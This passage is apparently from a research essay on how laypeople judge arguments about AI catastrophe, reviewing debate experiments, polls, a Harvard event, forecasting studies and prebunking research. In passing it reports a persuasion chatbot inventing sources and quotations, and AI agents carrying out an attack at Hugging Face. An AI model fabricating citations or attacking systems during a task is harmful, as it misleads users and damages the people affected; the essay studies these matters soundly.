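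A layperson can copy this procedure by asking a chatbot for the best case that AI will cause a catastrophe and the best case that it won't, then having each side answer the other. On this evidence, she would probably judge better than if she heard only one side. She shouldn't expect anything like 88%, though, because the most disputed parts of the case aren't in any text a program could check. A debater can quote METR's report on what the agents did at Hugging Face, but no text settles how hard it is to build AI systems that don't seek power.

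The debaters in these experiments were also evenly matched, since the same model argued both sides, but the sides in a public debate may not be. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown, and worries most that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the supply of arguments on important issues. A reader who hears both sides could still be misled if one side has far better AI.

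### A chatbot that argues for AI risk

A group of campaigners has built a chatbot to convince ordinary people that AI could kill everyone. Visitors type in why they doubt this, the chatbot answers, and they can then rate how much it changed their minds. When its makers presented it to other people worried about AI, one asked whether the same method could persuade people of something false, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The makers replied that the chatbot works because its conclusion is right and its arguments are valid and rigorous.

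Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o persuaded people in both directions, which is strong evidence against the general claim that an AI's persuasiveness depends on its being right. The chatbot's makers partly concede this, since one reason they keep its instructions private is that they worry someone could adapt them to argue for anything, true or not.

One critic tested the chatbot and found that it had invented sources. Its links led nowhere, and it attributed a figure of 69% and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither. The critic called it a propaganda bot. The makers answered that the chatbot had warned users about unreliable links and seldom discussed surveys. They also said that elsewhere in its conversations with the critic, it had correctly stated that most researchers don't think extinction is more likely than not. This is a fair defence against the charge of deliberate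 deception. But a visitor who doesn't follow the links can't tell a real finding from an invented one, and the experiments suggest that few would suspect anything.

None of this shows that the chatbot's conclusion is false. To find out whether its success is evidence about AI risk, its makers could build a second chatbot with equally careful instructions to argue that AI won't kill everyone, and randomly assign visitors to one of the two. If both changed minds equally often, being convinced by the first would be no evidence for its conclusion. We can't learn this from its users' ratings, partly because people who leave one may not be typical. Even on whether people changed their minds, the ratings are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on warnings written by people.

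### Can argument still justify belief?

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful. If such AI is widely available, people will meet many arguments that would have convinced them whether or not the conclusions were true. Being convinced by an argument would then no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion.

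Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Suppose you see a wall that looks red, and then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, a reader who learns that persuasive AI wrote many of the essays she reads has less reason to believe their conclusions, but no new reason to think them false. Alexander said something like this about himself and ancient history. The paper's argument would extend it to everybody, including people who used to be good at judging other people's arguments, on any subject where persuasive AI is common.

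One reply is that the defeat is only partial, since complete defeat requires a likelihood ratio of 1. The experiments came close to that ratio with a lone AI adviser, but debate improved people's judgement, and instructions to be truthful made GPT-4o less persuasive when it was promoting conspiracy theories. A defender of the paper could answer that it concerns future systems much more persuasive than these. Even so, the defeat applies only to the experience of being convinced, not to steps a reader can check herself. She can also read the arguments Carlsmith and Grace published before ChatGPT existed, though she has to judge those too.

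Taking the warning too far would also do harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists stubborn resistance to persuasion as a danger alongside AI that persuades too well, because distrust could stop people from using AI to reason better. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a person who refused to be moved by any AI would have resisted the one that promoted conspiracy theories, but she would also have gone on half believing her own theory after the other AI explained what was wrong with it.

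## What happens to people's beliefs when they hear AI risk arguments?

Most of the evidence on how laypeople judge arguments comes from experiments about exams, computer games and conspiracy theories. A few researchers have given people the case for AI catastrophe and compared their views before and after. People usually become slightly more worried, but almost none of these studies can show whether participants were responding to the quality of the argument.

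### A poll with an irrelevant argument in it

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to showing how AI risk arguments affect people's beliefs, though its polling is among the roughest. It describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. People first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. The pollsters call the project small and scrappy, and they did not check it carefully for errors.

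In the main round, 20% of the 500 people raised their estimate (about 100), 15% lowered it (about 75) and 65% gave the same answer. For the ten real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap this large between the number moving up and the number moving down would still occur about 6% of the time, so we can't be quite sure that the arguments raised worry at all.

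The eleventh argument was a control. The poll introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though some of them may have been rating whether AI would contribute to music, which is easy to believe. It came third from bottom for raising people's estimates, roughly as expected for an irrelevant argument. The changes in estimates are therefore weak evidence that people could tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one, but the ratings provide no such evidence. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the order could easily change if somebody repeated the poll.

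The pollsters thought some of the real arguments were weak, and those did roughly worst at raising estimates, except that the argument from expert opinion did worst of all. This argument was that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. But the average estimate among people in the poll was 24%, and the median was 11%. Somebody who starts at 24% and trusts experts should become less worried on learning that they say 5%, so people may have responded to this argument quite sensibly.

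The most surprising result came from the first round, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their risk estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. A 21-to-7 split or one more lopsided would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Many of those who became less worried said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates rose on average.

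People may have gone along with whatever they read last, as Alexander did with Velikovsky and his critics, or they may have recognized that the counterarguments were good. AI Impacts would have needed a version with bad counterarguments to distinguish these explanations. A commenter suggested a simpler test, adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the estimates go back up. Some individual answers fit neither explanation. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

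### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a book event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physics teacher Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent and severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table shows the changes by how much people had previously heard about the subject, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing.

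| Had heard about AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts had presumably heard the case before, so their estimates already took it into account and hearing it again gave them no reason to change their minds. Newcomers were hearing new arguments, which gave them some reason to change theirs. We would expect this pattern whether or not the arguments were sound, so it doesn't show that the talk worked on people who couldn't see through it. Kestin and Soares suggest a milder explanation, that experts were better placed to engage with the objections Kestin raised.

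There were also only ten self-described experts, and two of them accounted for all the downward movement. If experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would move up.

Other features of the event make the numbers hard to interpret. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title aren't typical, and they started at 50%, whereas the median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave. The survey asked about earlier familiarity only at the end, when people who had found the talk eye-opening might have decided that they had known little before it. That alone would produce part of the pattern in the table. There was also no control group that spent the hour on another subject, so we can't tell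 how much estimates would have drifted anyway.

The audience also became more confident. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares interpret the overall increase as a sign of greater clarity. It could also reflect the illusion of explanatory depth, since nobody asked the audience to explain anything.

### Videos, articles and a packet called "Doomsday"

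The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a larger 2023 study with a similar design. The Observatory, which wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults. Each of ten groups of 50 watched a video or read an article, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warnings or a 500-word explanation from Vox. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

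The rise was 4.8 points larger for videos than for articles. Video may persuade people more than text does, whatever the argument, but the videos and articles also differed in content. The study also lacked a control group, and one of its main measures could only detect increases in awareness. It counted people as more aware if they moved AI up their ranking of possible causes of extinction, and counted everyone else as unaffected, even those who moved it down. On that measure, awareness rose in 40% of people. Some of them may just have been reminded of AI. When the Observatory asked people to list three events that could end humanity, more than 90% didn't mention it.

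Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, checked more carefully that people had done the reading. They gave Americans packets of articles about AI, tested them on each article, and kept only the 815 who got at least seven of nine questions right. Of these, 97 had read a packet called "Doomsday", which excerpted three published pieces on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing.

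The results were inconclusive on whether the packet made people more worried about losing control of AI, the claim closest to the case for catastrophe. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the packet so that people wouldn't just repeat their earlier answers, but a change in wording can hide a real change in belief or make it look as if one occurred. The same problem affects the result on safety testing, but not the one on society, where the question was the same both times.

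The other 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks". The wording made little or no difference to their views, which is mildly reassuring because wording isn't evidence about AI. But the explanations didn't argue for anything, so we can't tell whether describing AI in human terms makes an argument about its dangers more convincing.

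### When the readers are AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* includes a small experiment as well as a survey. Severin Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, including one that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave. Each person then read one of four passages and answered again. The passages were a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a dramatic account of the near future, and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that mentioned no such dangers.

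People became slightly more concerned on average, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a big difference between the passages. The passages also took less than five minutes to read.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the 111, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But if ignorance were the whole explanation, we might expect a good introduction to change more minds than these passages did. Some readers had specific complaints, including one who reasonably objected that the passage extended a trend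 on a graph as if it could never level off, which was also Ehrlich's mistake.

AI experts hardly changed their beliefs, and we don't know why. They might have seen flaws that laypeople miss, or had firm opinions and little patience.

### Messages meant to make people act

Campaigners have also tested arguments about AI, mostly to find out which ones work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that were most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

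Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that these explanations come from other subjects and that they haven't tested them on AI. The results are weak evidence about belief. A parent could think AI might well end humanity and still be more likely to sign a petition about chatbots and children, because that problem already exists and a petition might help. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so the one that comes last could still persuade many people.

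Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that people may respond better to events than to authority. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, participants heard the story of the Hugging Face attack instead. Most hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

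This is partly encouraging, because laypeople can check the part of the case about the attack. However, Engagious gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the dangers sound like science fiction. Its outline of the story also leaves out that OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, so listeners who heard only the outline would have been misled.

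### Two months of argument

These people had an hour at most to consider the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks, in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics and 11 were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over the next year or two. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

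The sceptics read an introduction to the case for worry and asked specialists questions. Both groups argued online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned people barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Six concerned people lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a less severe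 AI takeover. The project counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or collapsed almost completely for a million years, so permanent AI rule over a large population wouldn't count. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Despite their different headline numbers, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

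Part of the disagreement was over what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future. Their position resembles epistemic learned helplessness, except that they distrusted the arguments themselves rather than, like Alexander, their own ability to judge them. They said they would change their minds if tests showed AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The Hugging Face attack is closer to this kind of evidence than anything available in 2023, though it isn't the test they had in mind. Nobody yet knows whether their distrust of theory makes them more accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists this among the questions still to study.

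The sceptics' stubbornness is also less surprising given how the Institute chose them. For the follow-up, it recruited people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament, so they had already heard the arguments and stayed unconvinced. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes that tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had four months to argue about threats to humanity, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't find out for decades whether they were right.

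People on opposite sides of other scientific disputes don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How far people moved

Percentage points make these studies hard to compare, because going from 0.1% to 5.1% takes far stronger evidence than going from 50% to 55%. The table below uses odds instead. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio that would justify a single person in changing their belief as much as each group did. The first three rows use averages and the last two use medians.

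| Study | What people met | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main round | One short argument | 24% | 25.3% | 1.1 |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour's talk and discussion | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One video or article | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics | Eight weeks of argument | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned | Eight weeks of argument | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

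Seen this way, the sceptics who "barely moved" gave the arguments about as much weight as the Harvard audience did. This reading is tentative, because the sceptics' *average* estimate fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%. Still, a group that starts at 0.1% can take an argument seriously and change its estimate so little that it seems to have ignored the argument.

The ratios are also fairly modest. The general experiments on evidence suggested that a typical lay reader who finds an argument convincing should update by a ratio of about 1.4, and these groups moved by similar amounts. So there is no sign that laypeople as a whole overreact to the case for AI catastrophe. But these are averages, and individual responses varied. In the AI Impacts poll, most people didn't move at all, and those who did moved in both directions, some of them by a lot.

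We also can't judge from the size of a change whether it was a mistake. If the argument is sound, the Harvard newcomers may have moved too little, and if it is badly flawed, they shouldn't have moved up at all. People whose beliefs don't change may have judged the argument well or not listened to it.

### Questions, politeness and time

Some of the movement may come from how the questions were asked rather than from the arguments. AI Impacts let people answer with a slider, a text box or buttons showing ranges. People who used sliders changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to pick the same point twice. Those who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. At Harvard, the lowest of the seven options was "under 5%", described as very unlikely or impossible, and four of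 the seven covered estimates of 40% or more. This may have helped raise the starting average to 50%. Harvard participants also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removes one of the main reasons for optimism.

People who read a warning and are immediately asked the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to see, and some will change their answers to be polite. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Anonymous answers reduce it but don't remove it, especially when the speaker is still in the room. A control group that reads something irrelevant also helps. Its members feel some of the same pressure, so researchers can subtract their change from everyone else's. Hou and colleagues had hundreds of people read neutral packets and could have used them as a control group, but they measured the Doomsday packet's effect only by comparing its readers'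 answers before and after.

None of the studies of laypeople included a follow-up, so they don't show how long changes in belief last. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. In the experiment that pitted AI against champion debaters, most of the effect faded within months. If the effect of a warning about AI fades as quickly, a layperson who fears that one evening's reading will permanently distort her beliefs may be worrying too much.

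### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have given people sound and flawed versions of the same AI risk argument and compared the results. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run, and it would directly test whether laypeople can tell sound arguments about AI risk from flawed ones.

The researchers would write two versions of one argument, such as the claim that AI systems will have reason to seize resources. The flawed version could rely on the shift in the meaning of "goal" that Grace noticed. The other would keep to one meaning and give evidence that training produces systems with goals in that sense. The two should match in length, tone, difficulty and confidence, so that only the reasoning differs. The researchers would also need a matching pair that argues against the danger. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish someone who becomes more worried by anything about AI from someone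 who is easily persuaded in general.

They need to know only which version has the flaw, not whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A panel of specialists, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, could decide, and the researchers would keep only the pairs on which both halves agreed. As with the arguments the Finnish volunteers sorted, this screening would make laypeople look better at judging the disputed steps than they are.

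Each person would read one version, chosen at random, and a control group would read about an unrelatedksubject such as AI and music. Half the people would give an estimate both before and after reading, and half only after, to show whether asking twice changes the answers. Everyone would type their estimate as a number in a text box, say separately whether they believed the premises and whether the premises supported the conclusion, and give another estimate a month later. The researchers would then have to tell people which versions were flawed.

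Suppose the sound versions move 40% of readers towards their conclusions and the flawed ones move 20%. Being moved would then be evidence that an argument is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and laypeople would have some reason to trust their reactions. If both versions move 30%, the ratio is 1, so being moved is no evidence of soundness, and Alexander's advice would be right for the average reader of these arguments. Comparing reactions to the warnings and the reassurances would also reveal any response bias, a general readiness to accept or reject arguments regardless of their quality.

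If the difference between versions were as large as in the general experiments on evidence, about 95 readers per version would give a good chance of detecting it. Four versions and a control would then require fewer than 500 people, about as many as AI Impacts recruited for its main round. Detecting a difference half that size would take nearly 400 readers per version, or about 2,000 in all.

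## Can people be trained to resist only the bad arguments?

If that experiment showed that laypeople can't tell sound arguments about AI from flawed ones, the obvious next step would be to teach them how. Psychologists have worked for more than sixty years on a method that seems suited to this, but they still disagree about whether it makes people better judges of arguments or just harder to persuade.

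### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire began this research in the early 1960s, using beliefs so common that his students had probably never heard anyone dispute them, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for the belief, and others read a few arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. When McGuire later gave both groups a stronger attack, the students who had read the refutations held on to the belief better, even when the attack used arguments they hadn't seen before. He called this inoculation because a weakened attack seemed to prepare people for a real one, much as a vaccine does.

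McGuire also protected the belief that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. His method helped students defend whatever belief he chose, whether or not it was true.

McGuire thought inoculation worked only for beliefs that nobody had challenged, but the psychologist Sander van der Linden thought it could also help people who had already encountered false claims, according to a profile from 1619 Education. Psychologists now often call the method prebunking. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 statement from the American Psychological Association, describes its two parts as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. The refutation can address one false claim or a technique that many false claims share. Teaching techniques looks fairer, because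 researchers don't have to decide who is right about every disputed fact.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos about such techniques: emotional language, self-contradiction, scapegoating, personal attacks and false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options). Each video gave a warning, an explanation and a harmless, funny example. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved people's judgement of which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.44) or share (0.10 to 0.34) by less.

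The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers saw a single test question asking them to name the technique in a headline. One headline claimed that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. Across 22,632 answers from viewers and a comparison group, the videos improved recognition by about 5%, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

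Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on Instagram in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. They showed young British adults a 19-second video warning about emotional manipulation, with a fake headline linking yoga to cancer. When they later asked 806 users about a different headline, 60% of those who had seen the video spotted the manipulation, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

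But every test headline on YouTube and Instagram *was* manipulative. A viewer who had started seeing manipulation everywhere would have scored perfectly.

### Skill and suspicion

To tell whether training has improved people's judgement, researchers also need to know how they respond to honest material. They can measure this using signal detection theory, which Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every flicker as a plane will never miss one, but he will also send pilots out to chase static. If he reports fewer flickers, he will raise fewer false alarms but miss some planes. This changes his response bias, meaning his general readiness to say yes, but his discrimination improves only if he gets better at telling planes from static.

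The same goes for arguments. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of the sound arguments she meets and 60% of the unsound ones. After discovering how often she has been wrong, she becomes warier and accepts only 50% of the sound ones and 28% of the unsound ones. Unsound arguments now fool her less than half as often. We can check whether her judgement has improved with the standard measure:

discrimination = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(share of unsound arguments accepted)

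Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 60% into 0.25 and 28% into −0.58. Her discrimination was 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and is now 0 − (−0.58) = 0.58, so she is no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Sound arguments still feel slightly more convincing to her, by about the same amount as before, but she now has to feel more convinced before she accepts any argument.

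Her new caution does change how strong her reactions are as evidence. Sound arguments now convince her 1.79 times as often as unsound ones, up from 1.33 times. If we assume that sound arguments have true conclusions and unsound ones have false conclusions, an argument that convinces her should raise her probability for its conclusion from 5% to 8.6%, rather than to 6.6% as before. But an argument that fails to convince her now reduces the odds of its conclusion by less than a third, when it used to halve them.

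Epistemic learned helplessness is an extreme version of the same shift. Alexander sets his standard for arguments about the Bronze Age so high that none can meet it. He avoids being persuaded by false theories like Velikovsky's, but he also rejects any outsider who is right, and he becomes no better at judging ancient history.

Whether the shift is worth making depends partly on how many of a field's arguments are unsound. The table shows how many mistakes our reader would make in judging 100 arguments, either by accepting an unsound one or by rejecting a sound one.

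| How she responds | Mistakes if 20 are sound | Mistakes if 80 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 |
| Accepts 80% of sound, 60% of unsound | 52 | 28 |
| Accepts 50% of sound, 28% of unsound | 32 | 46 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 |

In a field where most arguments are bad, she makes 20 fewer mistakes if she becomes warier, and 12 fewer still if she rejects every argument. In a field where most arguments are sound, the same caution leads her to make more mistakes. She has so little skill that she does best in either field by ignoring her own judgement. Alexander's policy therefore makes sense for someone who is bad at judging arguments in a field where most of them are bad.

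The best policy also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose only 20 of the arguments are sound, but missing one does four times as much harm as falling for an unsound one. Rejecting everything now does her as much harm as accepting everything (80 units each), and the two middle policies do almost equal harm, at 64 and 62 units. If falling for an unsound argument is the more harmful mistake, as it was for Mbeki's government, the case for caution is stronger. A layperson reading about AI catastrophe doesn't know what share of the arguments are sound or which mistake would do more harm, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about both.

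### Do the games teach skill?

Inoculation researchers have also made games, and the best known is *Bad News*. Players spend about 15 minutes playing a fake news producer who gains followers with six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. More than a million people have played it. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, but some left ratings of true headlines out of their main analysis or didn't report them at all.

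In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed the data from five papers on the game *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. In one experiment, the chance that a player would rate a random true headline above a random fake one rose from 73% to 75%. Among people who hadn't played, it rose from 70% to 71%. But the players also became clearly more inclined to call any headline false, and the same happened in seven of the eight groups that played either game.

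Across the pooled experiments, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the games and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or nothing. The difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. But its margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so the games might still teach a modest amount of skill that these studies were too imprecise to detect.

One study of 1,002 people in India found that they were substantially better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing the game *Bad News* (by 0.45 standard deviations). All of them rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them, and the improvement disappeared.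 They also point out that most people see much more true news than false, so general suspicion does more harm than good, as in the last column of the table.

The inoculation researchers replied with a bigger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. This moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works. Stafford still hesitates because all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the group's fake headlines tend to be unrealistically easy to spot, for instance, adding more of its experiments won't fix the problem.

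Another analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical in general, but no better at telling true information from false. Only paying people for correct answers made them better at this without making them more sceptical. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people, but it can't settle the matter because it measured only responses to misleading content. When Pfänder and Altay (2025) set out to do their own analysis in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they thought it was still unclear whether such training sharpens judgement or only adds scepticism.

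Some of the conflict may come from differences in what people are asked to tell apart. It is easier to learn to distinguish emotional posts from calm ones than true claims from false ones, and a study can report success at the first without showing any at the second. Khimani, in a summary for Harvard's public health school, concludes that inoculation helps people pick out highly emotional headlines but may not be enough to help them pick out true ones. Training people to recognise manipulation techniques can have a similar problem. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, first tested three videos on 1,583 people. All three helped viewers detect manipulative content, but only one improved their ability to distinguish it from other content.

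Training seems able to make people slightly better at telling good arguments from bad ones when the test closely resembles the training, but the evidence that it makes them better judges of what is true is weak. People may not have needed to be more suspicious anyway. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined studies of 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people already distinguish true from false news well. When they go wrong, they more often doubt true news than believe false news.

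### Outside the experiment

People who have learned to recognize a manipulation technique also have to notice it without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people the video on emotional language while they scrolled through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts when researchers had written every post in the feed to test for emotional manipulation. When the feed included other kinds of manipulation, or consisted of real tweets, the video had no clear effect on sharing.

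A Twitter trial reported in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) also found no change in what people posted, but it is weaker evidence. The trial targeted 967,640 accounts, but Twitter's advertising system showed the videos to only about 7.5% of them, and an effect on so few people would be nearly invisible in the total. The researchers could also get statistically significant results in opposite directions by choosing different time windows, which is a good reason to distrust any single striking result from a trial like this.

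The effects can fade within days. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested people 48 hours after they watched a training video. People who had also practised on some posts right after the video still did better than a control group, by 0.42 standard deviations, while those who had only watched it did no better (0.01). Many experiments test people immediately after training, and that test may itself provide the practice that makes the effects last.

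Reminders seem to make the training last longer. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested several kinds in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025). According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a memory-focused reminder preserved the whole effect of a video for 30 days, and watching the video again preserved about 86% of it. But up to 60% of participants in one experiment had dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have been the ones who remembered best.

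In the Instagram study, by contrast, 66% of the users who had seen the video spotted the manipulation five months after the first test, compared with 44% of the others, so the gap hadn't shrunk. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that it lasted because a single technique is easy to remember. But users in the video group could take the test only if they had watched at least half of the video, so they may have been more attentive to begin with. That difference would last five months even if they remembered nothing from the video.

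### Who would warn whom about AI?

Inoculating people against false claims requires someone to decide which claims are false. That is fairly easy for the claim that vaccines contain mind-control devices, but nobody has a list of false claims about AI catastrophe that both sides would accept.

Both an AI company and the makers of the chatbot that argues for AI risk could use McGuire's recipe to make a 20-second video. In one video, a narrator might warn that companies will try to reassure viewers with jokes about killer robots, and explain that ridicule isn't an argument. In another, a narrator might warn that campaigners will try to frighten viewers with stories about extinction, and explain that a vivid story isn't a forecast. Each narrator would play an example of the tactic, and both would have a point. Either video could make viewers harder for one side to persuade, and it would work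 equally well whichever side is right.

Teaching techniques avoids some of this, but the most popular lesson, on spotting emotional manipulation, is not neutral here. Someone who has just watched the Instagram video might dismiss the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as fearmongering, although it also plainly summarises the book's argument. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that content can be emotional without being fallacious, and reply that people could present the same content without exploiting emotion. That is harder when the conclusion itself is frightening. The other lessons apply to both sides. "Either we stop AI or we die" and "either we build it or China does" both leave out options. Critics who call worried researchers a cult and campaigners who say every sceptic is in the industry's pay both attack people instead of arguments. But learning to spot these techniques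 mostly teaches readers to discount bad slogans, and the hard questions are in work by people like Carlsmith and Grace, who write calmly and don't insult anyone.

A more useful course would teach people to spot the flaws that occur in careful arguments, such as words that change their meaning. Examples could include "goal" in the case for catastrophe and "normal" in the case against it. Students would need sound examples as well as flawed ones, or they would learn only suspicion. They would also need feedback on their answers. Adding exercises with feedback to *Bad News* and a similar game improved players' judgement slightly compared with the games alone, mainly because players got better at recognising real news. Nobody has tried such a course on arguments about AI.

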